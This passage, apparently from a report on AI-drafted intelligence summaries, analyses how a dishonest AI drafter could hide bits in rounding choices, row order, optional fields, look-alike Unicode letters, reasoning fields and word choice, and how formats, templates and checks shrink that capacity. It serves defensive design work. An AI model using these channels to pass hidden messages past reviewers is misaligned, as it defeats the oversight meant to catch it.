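The drafter can still choose between two times, because 0620 rounds to 0615 but the 5-minute margin also permits 0624, which rounds to 0630. Other reports could allow more such choices. An estimate of 8 to 12 trucks would fit both the 0–9 and 10–19 bands, and a radio transmitter's position might be uncertain across the line between two map squares. If the position, time and number each lie across one boundary, eight different messages pass review, and the choice among them can carry 3 bits. A position near a corner where four squares meet would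 add one more bit. At 3 bits per message, a drafter would need nine messages to send the eight-digit map reference.

A stricter rule that makes the drafter round the best estimate in the record removes even these bits. Under that rule, 0620 always becomes 0615, and the drafter can no longer start from 0624. A program that fills the fields straight from the record has the same effect, as long as the AI did not also write the record.

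Rounding the position loses no information. The intercept located the trucks only to within a 100-metre square, and the ten-digit reference was worse because it implied that somebody knew their position to within a metre. The other two roundings do lose information. There were at most 14 trucks, but a unit that reads "10–19" has to prepare for 19. A time of 0615, rounded to the nearest quarter-hour, means between about 0607 and 0622, but the intercept allows for times up to 0625. Naming the quarter-hour in which the event fell would be better, because all the possible times lie between 0615 and 0630, though that window is still slightly wider than the evidence requires.

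Giving both ends of each range exactly as recorded would avoid these losses, but it works badly if the only check is a guard that does not have the intercept. Two fields that each take a number from 1 to 99 allow 4,950 valid ranges, or 12.3 bits, whereas ten bands allow only 3.3 bits. Bands are therefore better unless someone compares every message with its record. They also protect the source better, because they hide how precise the intercept was.

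Checking the entries against the intercept reduces the capacity more than rounding does. Rounding alone takes it from 54 bits to about 34, because a guard that checks only the message would still accept any combination of a million map squares, 96 quarter-hours, ten bands and 16 activities. Checking against the intercept then takes it to 3 bits or less. The 34 bits somewhat overstate the danger, because a drafter that used them freely would report trucks where there were none, and a patrol would eventually notice.

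The comparison has to happen on the high side, where the intercept is. In *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns against thinking of the connection between two networks as a single appliance that eliminates risk. For coded messages, that suggests having a program or person on the high side compare each entry with the record and sign the message, and having the guard at the boundary check the signature and the format. The signature requirement in ASD's rules could serve this purpose, although the rules do not require the signer to compare a message with its sources.

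### Choices outside the main fields

A format can fix every value and still let the drafter choose which fields to fill. Including or omitting an optional set can carry up to 1 bit. Allowing "unknown" adds more capacity when a field has few acceptable entries. In the original time field, it would have raised the number of acceptable entries from 11 to 12, adding about a tenth of a bit. After rounding, most fields have only one acceptable entry, so "unknown" adds a full bit to each. If all four fields accepted it and the reviewer let it pass as harmless caution, the truck report would go from two possible versions to 24, or 4.6 bits. The remedy is to allow "unknown" only when the record is blank, and to require an optional set whenever the record has something to put in it.

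The format fixes the sequence of the sets, but the order of rows within a repeated set can still carry information. Some reports, for example, have one row for each group of vehicles. Ten different rows can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, so the drafter can encode 21.8 bits without changing any value. Sorting the rows by time and then by position, with a further rule for ties, removes those bits. If the drafter also chooses the message type, and two types suit the same facts, that choice can encode one more bit.

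The header needs the same attention as the body. The *MMHS Application Profile* (2023) from Isode, a maker of military messaging software, lists rules that a guard can apply to the whole message. They include blocking addresses outside approved domains and limiting the length of the subject line, the size of the text, and the number of values in a field such as the recipient list. These limits reduce the drafter's choices but do not remove them. If a drafter can copy a message to any combination of ten units, including none, the address list can carry 10 bits. A limit of three units reduces that to 7.5 bits, and a fixed distribution list reduces it to zero. The subject line is easy to overlook because it looks like a label, but 60 characters of ordinary prose would hold about 36 bits, more than all the coded fields in the truck report.

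The XML form restores some layout choices that the slash form had removed, since XML files can differ in spacing, comments and other ways that do not affect the values. MITRE (2013), the American research organisation, warns in a set of slides that a valid XML document can still cause trouble, for example through unconstrained data. A schema (the file of rules for an XML document) may require only that a field contain text, which makes almost any text valid. The same slides list canonicalization (rewriting a file in a standard form) among the security tools for XML. Isode sells a gateway that converts messages from several standard formats into one XML form before they cross the boundary, which it says stops attacks that exploit a particular messaging protocol and makes the messages easier to verify. Conversion also removes the drafter's choice of format, and if the converter builds the file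 from the values alone, it removes the spacing and comments too.

### Remarks, and facts that fit no field

The remarks field is hard to abolish because it has a legitimate use. In the truck report, it holds the message's only judgement, that the gathering is unusual for the site, which no other field can express. Without remarks, the drafter would have to leave the judgement out or force it into the nearest code. Forcing it can be worse than leaving it out. If the trucks were taking on fuel and the list had no code for that, a drafter who chose ASSEMBLING would be reporting something the evidence did not show, in a form that looks entirely reliable.

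There seem to be no public figures on how often users write remarks because no coded field fits, or when one would do. The most common type of USMTF message is the General Administrative message, which consists mainly of prose under a few standard headings. This suggests that many writers find the coded types too narrow, but it is weak evidence about vehicle reports, because administrative business is more varied. *Automatic information sanitizer* assumes that even well-defined formats contain free text, and it expects automatic release to work best where the system can simply delete that text, but it does not discuss how much useful information readers would lose. An agency could find out fairly easily by sampling old messages and counting the remarks that changed what the recipient did.

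Limiting the length of the remarks is the mildest restriction, but the limit would have to be very short. At 0.6 bits per character, holding the remarks to 20 bits would allow 33 characters, one too few for "GATHERING IS UNUSUAL FOR THIS SITE". Writers would also abbreviate to fit, and each word they could shorten in two ways would give a dishonest drafter another choice. The rate of 0.6 comes from full sentences, so the rate for clipped military prose could well be higher.

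The set of permitted characters also matters. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, lists a 2018 paper called *Unicode Security Risks* among its publications, alongside guidance on inspecting images, video, email and web traffic. Unicode, the standard that gives a number to every character in the world's scripts, includes characters from different scripts that look the same. A Latin capital A and a Cyrillic one are indistinguishable in most typefaces, so a drafter could use one for 0 and the other for 1. More than half of the letters in ordinary English have a Cyrillic double when written in capitals, so a 200-character remark could hide around 100 bits without changing a word, on top of the 120 in the phrasing. A field that accepts only unaccented Latin capitals, digits and a few punctuation marks prevents this entirely.

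Common remarks can also be turned into codes. A yes/no field for "unusual for this site" would hold at most 1 bit, and less if a rule defined "unusual" by the number of vehicles normally there. Adding a field is slow, because the control board has to approve it and then every system that reads the messages needs the update. When USMTF 2011 was the upcoming edition, Systematic listed the 1998, 2000 and 2004 versions as still in use on operational systems. Some units that need a new code could therefore be unable to read it for ten years or more. A board can also only add codes for facts that somebody has already wanted to report.

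For the rest, the format could split the message, sending the coded fields at once and the remarks after a person had rewritten them from the intercept or a second model had paraphrased them. A patrol would know immediately where the trucks were, and might learn an hour later that the trucks had never gathered there before.

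## Templated summaries: what is lost when a model fills slots instead of writing

Coded messages are hard to read for people who don't use them every day, and a town police force may have no software to display them. In a templated summary, a model picks a value for each slot, and a program inserts the values into sentences that a person wrote in advance. This gives readers ordinary sentences but leaves the model about as little choice as coded fields do.

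People also use "template" more loosely, for a label around a finished product or a list of headings with prose under each. A label has no effect on the text inside it. Headings fix the order of the topics. In a truck report with four topics, that removes a choice among 24 orders, or 4.6 bits, but the model can still write any prose under each heading. A text comes close to a canonical form only if its slots accept only listed values, because the same values then always produce the same words.

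### The NGA's "template" is a label

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has probably the best-known AI template in American intelligence, and it seems to be a label. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, described it in a June 2025 talk. It goes around every AI-generated product and carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). A matrix shows whether the machine analysed the image or disseminated the product. A spokesperson added that software fills in these details from information in the product.

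Whitworth wanted commanders and the president to know when a machine had made what they were reading, so they could ask further questions. He described no limits on how a model may phrase the text inside the border. The agency would not release the full wording or a picture of the template, so the template could contain formatting rules he did not mention.

The label could still help a little against hidden signals. An auditor who wants to compare many AI-written products, looking for odd patterns, first has to know which products those are. But Whitworth also said that no human hands had touched them. If that is literally true of a product's text, nobody has reworded it, and a signal in the wording would reach the reader intact. (In the same talk he said that people may need to double-check a model's work in areas such as targeting and warning.)

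The NGA has talked about AI several times since, apparently without mentioning the label again. In *National Security Space Programs*, his March testimony to Congress as the agency's deputy director, Markham (2026) said that automated tools now do about 30% of basic analytic work. Bredenkamp (2026), Whitworth's successor, wrote in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture* about hiring people who can deliver "AI-enabled GEOINT production". In May she promised an AI framework "very soon" and said that humans would stay in the loop on the most important decisions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026).

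The remark closest to slot-filling came in June from Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the NGA's associate director for operations. MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* reports that he said the agency structures its analysts' observations and feeds them back into its AI systems. A program that writes summaries would need structured observations, but Baker presented them as a way to speed up analysis and did not mention using them to write reports.

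### How a program writes the summary

For the truck report, a slot-filling system could work like this:

1. On the high side, the model reads the intercept and reasons about it in as much free prose as it needs. This reasoning never leaves the high side.
2. The model outputs one value for each slot, and software rejects anything that is not on the slot's list.
3. A person or a program compares each value with the intercept.
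4. A fixed program inserts the values into the template, and the result goes forward for release.

The template might have six slots:

> [Time], [number] [vehicles] were [activity] in grid square [position]. This is [normal / unusual] for the site.

With the values filled in, it reads:

> Between 0615 and 0630 on 4 May, 10 to 19 trucks were assembling in grid square 482 917. This is unusual for the site.

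The program supplies all the grammar, such as "truck was" when there is only one truck. The drafter can't change any of it, so the summary can carry exactly as much hidden information as a coded message with the same slots. An agency could also send only the values across the boundary and have a copy of the program on the low side turn them into sentences, so that no text written on the high side would cross.

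Step 2 can use constrained decoding, which stops a model from producing anything outside a given format. Before the model picks each token, software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the others so that they again add to 100%. Suppose each entry is one token, and the model gives 60% to "10–19", 15% to "0–9" and 25% to "about a dozen", which is not on the list. The software removes "about a dozen" and divides the other two probabilities by their total, 75%, which makes them 80% and 20%.

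The output is now certain to be a listed value, but it may be the wrong one. A model could also choose "0–9" to signal something, so step 3 is still necessary.

Releasing a model's "reason" field to the low side would undo much of this protection. Developers often include this field in structured output and ask the model to use it to explain its answer in prose before giving it. At Roger and Greenblatt's rate, 500 characters of reasoning could hide about 300 bits. The program therefore has to discard the field before release, even if readers would find it useful.

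### The choices that survive

The model may still be able to choose which events to report. Suppose a day's intercepts describe six gatherings of vehicles, and a reviewer would accept a summary of any combination of them. There are 64 possible selections, including none, so the choice can carry 6 bits. A quota of exactly three events still leaves 20 selections, or 4.3 bits. Requiring the model to report every gathering of ten or more vehicles removes almost all of the choice, but a gathering estimated at 8 to 12 vehicles would remain optional unless the rule also specified which number to use.

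A model's choice of which events to report is harder to check than the values it fills in. A reviewer can compare six slot values with one intercept in a minute or two, but must go through everything the model read to find an event it left out. A separate program that logs events as they arrive can at least count them and flag a missing report.

Within one report, the rounding and tie-break rules for coded fields leave only one correct entry for every slot in the truck summary except the last, which requires judgement. If the site has few past records, a reviewer might accept either "normal" or "unusual", so the choice between them can carry 1 bit of information. Defining "unusual" as more vehicles than on 95% of days in the past year would remove that choice, but this requires a year of vehicle counts from the site.

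As with coded fields, the model may leave a slot blank only when the record is blank too. The program should then print "not assessed" rather than drop the last sentence, because a reader who sees no comment may assume the gathering was normal.

Under these rules, the truck summary can carry 1 bit, compared with 85 or more for the same report in free prose. The timing and number of reports still matter, as they do for every format.

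### What slot-filling costs the model

A language model does part of its thinking in the text it writes, so a form with no room for intermediate steps may lead to worse answers. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a paper on small models, singles out wrong answers in a valid schema as the concerning case. A guard that checks only the format would let them through.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) measured how much a fixed format hurt the performance of four commercial models on problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. The hardest mathematics test had 100 competition problems. In the free condition, each model had only to think step by step and give an answer. In the structured condition, it had to fill in a long form in JSON, a common data format, with fields for its understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer.

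Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored almost the same when it answered freely (89.3%) as with the form (88.7%). Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, a loss of about 36 points, and GPT-4o-mini lost 28. To test whether the long instructions caused the drop, Fan also asked for the same elements in ordinary prose. Haiku then scored 80.7%, so most of its loss came from the form. On easy school problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points.

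Fan then had the models reason freely before putting the result into JSON. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a separate set of runs, so the scores differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Free answer | Reasoning inside the form | Reasoning first, form afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0 | 54.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 42.0 | 58.3 |
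| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6 | 37.4 | 56.7 |

Fan thinks weaker models do worse because they have little capacity to spare on a hard problem and use some of it to keep track of brackets and fields. This fits GPT-4o-mini well but Haiku less well, because 49% of Haiku's structured answers hit the length limit and were cut off. When Fan raised the limit fourfold, Haiku's loss shrank from 36 points to 4.7. Most of the loss therefore came from the length limit, a setting an agency could change.

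The result for the strong model is also less certain. When Fan later retested Sonnet with the long form, it scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in an earlier run, while its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to changes in how the provider was serving the model. That may be right, but because the drop appeared only with the long form, it is hard to distinguish from a penalty for using the form. An even stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, lost about 5 points on another set of competition problems, a difference that could be due to chance.

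Fan's tests of shorter forms may be more relevant to a slot-filling system. With one field for reasoning and one for the answer, Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as, or better than, when they answered freely. With only an answer field, GPT-4o dropped from 56% to 17%, although the other three models lost little or nothing. The length of the form and the room for reasoning both matter, and a template for trucks can be short.

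Other experiments from 2026 disagree about how general the penalty is. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic problems. The six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lost about 1 to 9 points on average when they had to use a structured format. Three of the four commercial models lost nothing when no software enforced the format, and one of those three, Haiku, gained a point or two. The forms were simpler than Fan's long one, which again suggests that Haiku's large loss on Fan's form came mainly from the form's length.

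Lee and colleagues traced most of the loss to the request for a format, which seemed to make models cut their visible reasoning short. Constrained decoding added little to the loss in most cases. The one major exception was GPT-5.4-nano, a small commercial model, which solved 89% of the mathematics problems when it could answer freely and did as well in JSON. When software forced it to write XML, its score fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". Military message formats have XML versions, so it would be safer to let a model write JSON and have a program convert the result.

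The most favourable evidence comes from Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because the free and the structured conditions used different prompts. When the prompt and format were held constant, the open models they tested generally did as well or better with software enforcing the format. Limiting the answer to valid values helped most, with gains of up to 17.4%. For example, when the task was to join the last letters of four names, the software allowed only four-letter answers.

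They also give a short proof. Let p be the probability that the model would give the right answer unaided, and let Z be the product of the permitted tokens' total probability at each step toward that answer. Masking changes p to p/Z. Since Z is at most 1, masking never makes the right answer less likely. In the example above, 60% divided by 0.75 gave 80%.

The proof assumes that the right answer is on the list. If it is not, masking sets its probability to zero, and the model has to pick a false answer. The assumption is safe for competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but it often fails for reports about the world, as in the earlier case of trucks that were refuelling when the list had no code for fuelling. A list of activities therefore needs an entry such as "other", even though it gives the drafter one more option.

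Reasoning first and formatting afterwards holds up well across these studies. Lee and colleagues ran 72 comparisons on open-weight models, and answering freely before reformatting significantly improved results in 42 and worsened them in 2. In a similar arrangement, Nguyen and colleagues had a second model extract the answer from the first model's reasoning. Limiting that answer to valid values added about 3 to 6 points for each of six models. The two-step approach roughly doubles the text the models must generate, but it doesn't increase the released report's capacity to carry hidden information, because the reasoning stays on the classified network.

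The size of the penalty for intelligence reports is unclear. Copying a time and a position out of an intercept is much easier than competition mathematics, and Lee and colleagues expect a smaller penalty for simple extraction. Filling the judgement slot is closer to the hard problems. An agency that runs a strong commercial model with a short form would probably lose little accuracy, but one that runs a small open model on its own hardware should test the model with the form first.

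### What readers gain and lose

No public study seems to have compared templated and free-text intelligence reports. Hospitals have studied a similar question for years, because radiologists can either dictate their findings as prose or enter them in a structured form.

Most results favour structured reports over free text. In *Structured reporting of head and neck ultrasound examinations* (2019), nine examiners wrote both structured and free-text reports on 43 patients. The structured reports were 94.4% complete and the free-text ones 45.6%, and four raters found the structured reports easier to read. However, they took longer to write, averaging 176.5 seconds against 107.3. A newer ultrasound study, *The influence of structured reporting*, found a wider gap, with accuracy scores of 77.3% for structured reports and 12.5% for free text. The free-text score is so low that the scoring probably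 counted missing details as errors.

This evidence has a weakness, because a completeness score is the share of expected items that a report contains, and reports written on a form that lists those items are bound to score well. If a patient has something unusual that the form has no place for, the score may not reflect the omission.

Several of the comparisons also changed more than the format. In *Structured reporting of dental panoramic images in a hospital-based radiology setting*, 96% of the free-text reports omitted key features, compared with 3% of the structured ones. But radiologists wrote the free-text reports during normal work, while a dentist, who presumably knew better what dentists look for, wrote the structured ones for the study. In *Accuracy of Outsourced Radiology Reports in Emergency Surgical Care*, the odds that an abdominal scan report mentioned the spleen were about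 eight times higher for structured reports. The hospital's own radiologists wrote 77% of the structured reports and 54% of the free-text ones, so some of the difference may come from who wrote them.

Readers also tend to prefer structured reports. In *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication*, 15 of 18 radiologists rated a structured report with a standard word list "very clear", and only one gave the free-text version that rating. They judged only one pair of reports, though. *The role of structured reporting and structured operation planning*, a study of sinus surgery, generally favours structure but acknowledges the main objection, a claim that too rigid a form can get in the way of experienced readers.

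Weather forecasting is a closer match to a program that writes sentences. In *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts*, Reiter, Sripada and colleagues (2005) studied how forecasters turn numbers into words and found large differences between them. Forecasters preferred different near-synonyms, and some meant different things by the same word. *Human Variation and Lexical Choice* (Reiter and Sripada, 2002) cites evidence that people in general probably attach slightly different meanings to words.

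The researchers therefore built a forecast generator, SumTime-Mousam, with fixed rules for converting data to words. It avoided words that only a few forecasters used and words that different people understood differently. When forecast users compared its texts with human ones, they seemed to prefer the computer's, partly because of the word choice. Arria's *Choosing Words to Clearly Describe Data*, a later account of the work, gives "by midnight" as a phrase that nearly everyone read the same way. Arria sells software that writes reports from data, so it has an interest in the result. The users' preference also does not show that they made better decisions.

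The forecast results are encouraging for templates, because the varied wording that confused readers could also let a drafter hide a signal. Removing that variation does readers no harm and may help them. The radiology results suggest a similar benefit from making slots mandatory. A model that must fill every slot has fewer chances to signal by omission and is also less likely to leave something out by accident. Doctors needed an extra minute to fill in a form, but that delay hardly matters for a program.

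The evidence transfers less well to content that nobody foresaw. A weather forecast covers the same few quantities every day, and a radiologist's form can list the organs because nearly all patients have them. Intelligence reports are often valuable because they describe something new. Suppose four of the trucks at the depot carried bridging equipment, which could mean a river crossing. A person writing freely would put that first. The template's nearest value for vehicles is "trucks", so the summary would be accurate but omit the bridging equipment, which the reader most needed to know about.

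A template could include one more yes/no slot to show when a summary is incomplete. If the slot is set to yes, the program would print a fixed sentence such as "The originator holds further releasable information on this event." The slot would add at most 1 bit of information to the report, and the reader could then request the rest through the tearline procedure. A person who has seen the intercept would write the reply, because a model answering in free prose would regain all the freedom of wording that the template had removed.

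## Fixed vocabularies: one permitted word for each meaning

Some intelligence reports consist mainly of argument, which nobody can divide into slots in advance. An agency can keep the prose but restrict its words with a controlled vocabulary, a closed list of permitted words, each with one stated meaning. American intelligence agencies have such a list for expressing probability, and the aerospace industry has one for writing whole sentences.

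### Fourteen terms for seven levels

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) retells the story as a warning about vague language. Sherman Kent of the CIA shared this concern, and his essay *Words of Estimative Probability* is about finding language that conveys an exact judgement to the reader.

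The current American rule is in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive remains on ODNI's archived list, under the same notice of review as the tearline directive. An analyst must use one of two sets of terms to express a probability.

| Probability | One set | The other set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
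| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

If a report uses one set of terms throughout, the choice of set can carry 1 bit, however many judgements the report contains. If it mixes the sets, each judgement can carry a bit, so a report with ten judgements can carry ten. Directive 203 strongly encourages analysts not to mix terms, but allows it if they add a disclaimer that the terms mean the same thing. The disclaimer helps honest readers, but it also lets a dishonest drafter vary the words. Deleting one of the sets would remove these bits, and the reader would lose nothing.

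Even with a single set of terms, the drafter can still choose which outcome to describe. The scale is symmetrical, so "the trucks will likely leave tonight" and "the trucks are unlikely to stay tonight" state the same probability. The choice between them can carry 1 bit per judgement and may also influence the reader. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told it had "some possibility" of working as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although another group had assigned the two phrases the same probability. A format can remove this choice by naming the event in advance, such as "departure within 24 hours", and requiring the drafter to give the probability that it happens.

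### How much the choice of level can carry

A reviewer who has no evidence to test a judgement might accept any of the seven levels, so the choice of level can carry up to 2.8 bits. A choice among whole percentages from 1 to 99 could carry up to 6.6 bits.

The levels also help when the reviewer does have the evidence. Suppose the evidence supports any figure from 60% to 75%. A drafter who writes whole percentages can choose among 16 values, which is 4 bits, but a drafter limited to the list can only write "likely". If the evidence supports 70% to 85%, percentages still allow 4 bits, while the terms allow 1 because both "likely" and "very likely" would pass.

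Neighbouring levels share a boundary, so a probability of exactly 80% is both "likely" and "very likely". Such ties would be common because every boundary is a multiple of five, as were about three-quarters of the forecasts that Friedman and colleagues analysed. When a forecast fell on a boundary, they rounded it up or down at random. An agency should avoid random rounding because a drafter could pass off a deliberate choice as chance. A rule that always selects the level nearer to 50% would work better.

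The list covers only the probability. Analysts may also state their confidence in the basis for a judgement, usually as low, moderate or high, which adds at most 1.6 bits if nobody checks the choice. The only restriction in Directive 203 on the confidence level is that it can't appear in the same sentence as the probability. Under the directive, analysts are also supposed to explain why they are uncertain and what would change their minds. This explanation is ordinary prose, so the drafter has as much freedom there as in the context beside a tearline's credibility field.

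### What readers lose when levels replace numbers

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when a verbal level replaces a number. Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 numerical forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date.

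The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared error of a forecast. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance, the score is 0.16 (0.4 squared) when the event happens and 0.36 when it does not, so lower scores are better. The researchers then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its level. A forecast of 70%, for example, became 67.5%, the midpoint of "likely". They then calculated the percentage by which each group's score worsened on each question.

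The table gives the average loss for each group. Trained groups had an hour of forecasting instruction and worked in teams. Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. The bit counts are the most information each scale could carry if nobody checked the level.

| Scale | Bits | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Trained groups | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 203's seven levels | 2.8 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 6.1% |
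| Seven equal bands | 2.8 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 3.3% | 40.4% |
| Three confidence levels | 1.6 | 11.8% | 5.9% | 17.8% | 236.1% |
| Two levels, above or below 50% | 1.0 | 31.4% | 15.0% | 48.6% | 562.0% |

Restricting forecasts to Directive 203's levels reduced accuracy very little for most forecasters. Superforecasters lost more, 6.1% on average, but their median loss was only 1.7%, so a minority of questions must account for much of the average.

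Seven equal bands have the same hidden capacity as Directive 203's levels but reduce superforecasters' accuracy far more, mainly at the ends of the scale. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it does not happen. The Brier score is 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to Directive 203's lowest level makes it 3%, which scores 0.0009, while rounding it to the lowest of seven equal bands makes it about 7%, which scores 0.005. All three scores are tiny, but the last is about 50 times the first, which is how a loss can exceed 500%.

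An agency can therefore improve accuracy by choosing the boundaries well, without giving the drafter more levels. If it wants more levels, it could offer about 11, the number the average superforecaster could use reliably. That would allow 3.5 bits, still well below the 6.6 for whole percentages.

These results have limits as a guide to intelligence reports. The participants forecast events an average of 76 days before the question closed, whereas many intelligence judgements concern the present, such as why the trucks are at the depot. Friedman and colleagues expected precision to be worth more for such judgements but had no data to test this. They also simulated verbal forecasts by rounding numbers, which assumes that a reader takes "likely" to mean 67.5%.

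### How people read the words

Readers often interpret these terms differently from their official definitions. Wintle and colleagues showed 924 people, mostly from Australia, sentences from American intelligence reports that used Directive 203's terms, and asked for the lowest and highest probability they thought the writer of each sentence meant. The researchers then divided the overlap between this range and the official one by the full span of both. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, the overlap with the official 5–20% was 10 points out of 19, or 53%.

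The average overlap was 32% with words alone. A link to the official table raised it only to 39%, partly because about half the participants never opened the table. Putting the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", raised the overlap to 66%.

The brackets add no room for hidden information, because the word determines the range and a program can insert it. They would also help allied readers, whose own scales may differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, NATO uses "likely" for 60–90%, compared with 55–80% in Directive 203.

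An agency could also drop the words and print only the seven ranges, which would carry the same 2.8 bits as the seven words. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read a hypothetical assessment that used NATO's scale. Their interpretations agreed better with the official meaning when they saw numerical ranges, with or without the words, than when they saw words alone.

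Defenders of words argue that numbers suggest more precision than an analyst has. Friedman and colleagues quote Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading intelligence textbook and asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond greater conviction. The tournament partly answers him, since rounding discarded useful information. But rounding most forecasters' estimates to Directive 203's levels lost so little that his objection to exact percentages still has some force. It is weaker against printing the range, which shows the reader how imprecise the judgement is.

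Some practitioners find even seven levels too many. A contributor to The Cipher Brief calls the scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and recalls debates over whether something was likely or very likely, when the customer needed to know only that it was likely. The writer also believes that analysts seldom use the directive's scale. One prominent report, the 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the American election, listed fourteen probability terms, but Friedman and colleagues found none of them in its key judgements, which gave confidence levels instead. An agency can hold an AI drafter to the list more easily than an analyst, because software can reject other common probability words, although it will not recognise every hedge.

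### How language models use the words

A model may use "unlikely" for a different probability than the list gives. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to put a number on each of 11 probability words, ten times per word, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models tended to assign higher probabilities to the other words. The largest gap was for "possible" (about 51% for models and 37% for people). People also disagree widely about that word, and Directive 203 leaves it out.

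These differences could mislead a reader even if the model's estimate is sound. If a model writes "an attack is unlikely" for a probability higher than most people take "unlikely" to mean, the reader will underestimate the risk.

The researchers also tested whether models were consistent with themselves. They gave each model a number, asked for a word that matched it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word meant. GPT-5.5's second number differed from the original by 4.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. A model that answered 50 every time would have been off by 25 points on average, and four small models did worse.

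Some models also chose different words when given the same number again. In five attempts, GPT-5.4 almost always gave the same word, while Gemma4 8B, a small Google model, gave about three different ones. This variation is harmless in a draft with no hidden signal, but it would help conceal one, because an auditor could not treat a change of wording as suspicious.

Earlier models differed from people more often, though the studies used different words and human data. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) found that GPT-4 differed from people on 12 of 17 expressions, and that the medians for "likely" were 15 percentage points apart. They also gave it 20 measurements and asked it to choose a phrase for the probability that the next one would fall in a certain range. It did better than random guessing but was often inconsistent.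 One of the researchers, describing this work in Fortune (2026), wrote that chatbots in general often fail to match people. The preprint does not support such a broad conclusion, because the models it tested were already old by then.

Petridis and colleagues did not show the models Directive 203's ranges, and a model that had them in its instructions would probably do better. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models to use hedging phrases that match their confidence, based on a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions. Such training might make honest drafts clearer, but it would not stop a drafter from choosing a different phrase to send a signal.

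It is safer to have the model give a percentage inside the classified network and a program look up the term. The program would turn 72% into "likely (55–80%)" every time, much as it fills a slot in a template. It would also discard the exact figure, so the difference between 72% and 73% could not carry information out of the network. As with slot values, a reviewer would still have to check the percentage.

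### A controlled language for whole sentences

Probability terms make up only a small part of a report. ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English (STE), a standard for technical manuals, restricts most of the other words. Its owner, ASD, represents European aerospace, security and defence industries and is not the Australian Signals Directorate.

ASD's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that European airlines asked for a common form of English in 1979 because manufacturers wrote their maintenance manuals in very different styles. Many airline staff were not native speakers, and a misread instruction could cause an accident. The current version, Issue 9, dates from January 2025. According to ASD, it has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words and about 1,200 prohibited ones, with suggested replacements.

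Where English has several words for one meaning, the dictionary generally approves only one. A writer must use "start" and not "begin", "commence", "initiate" or "originate". If all five would fit a sentence, a free choice among them could carry 2.3 bits, and the dictionary removes that choice.

Each approved word also generally has one meaning and one part of speech. "Fall" means to move down by the force of gravity, so it cannot describe a drop in price. "About" means "concerned with", so a writer who means "approximately" has to use that word. "Check" is a noun, so "check the lights" has to be written as "do a check of the lights".

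The writing rules also restrict sentences. STE requires the active voice in procedures, and in descriptions it allows the passive only when nobody knows who or what performed the action. It also bars most words ending in "-ing". According to TechScribe's *ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English*, a descriptive sentence may have no more than 25 words, and writers may not use the present perfect tense ("have received").

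STE lets companies add technical nouns and verbs from their own field, because no general dictionary could include every aircraft part. The approved words also change. Issue 9 updated 555 dictionary entries, according to ASD, and the next issue is due in January 2028. Zambrini and Chiarello, who work on the standard, tracked which entries beginning with A, B and C maintainers added, kept or removed over thirteen editions. Guards and drafting systems would need each update, as they would with message formats.

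ASD says that STE helps native speakers as well as people with limited English, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* gives no comprehension test results to support this. The claim is plausible for maintenance instructions, where ambiguity can be dangerous, but readers of intelligence reports may have different needs.

### The truck report in Simplified Technical English

Assuming the dictionary approves its everyday words, the truck report could read:

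> At approximately 0620 on 4 May, 10 to 14 trucks were at the depot at grid 482 917. This quantity is unusual for this site.

It could also read:

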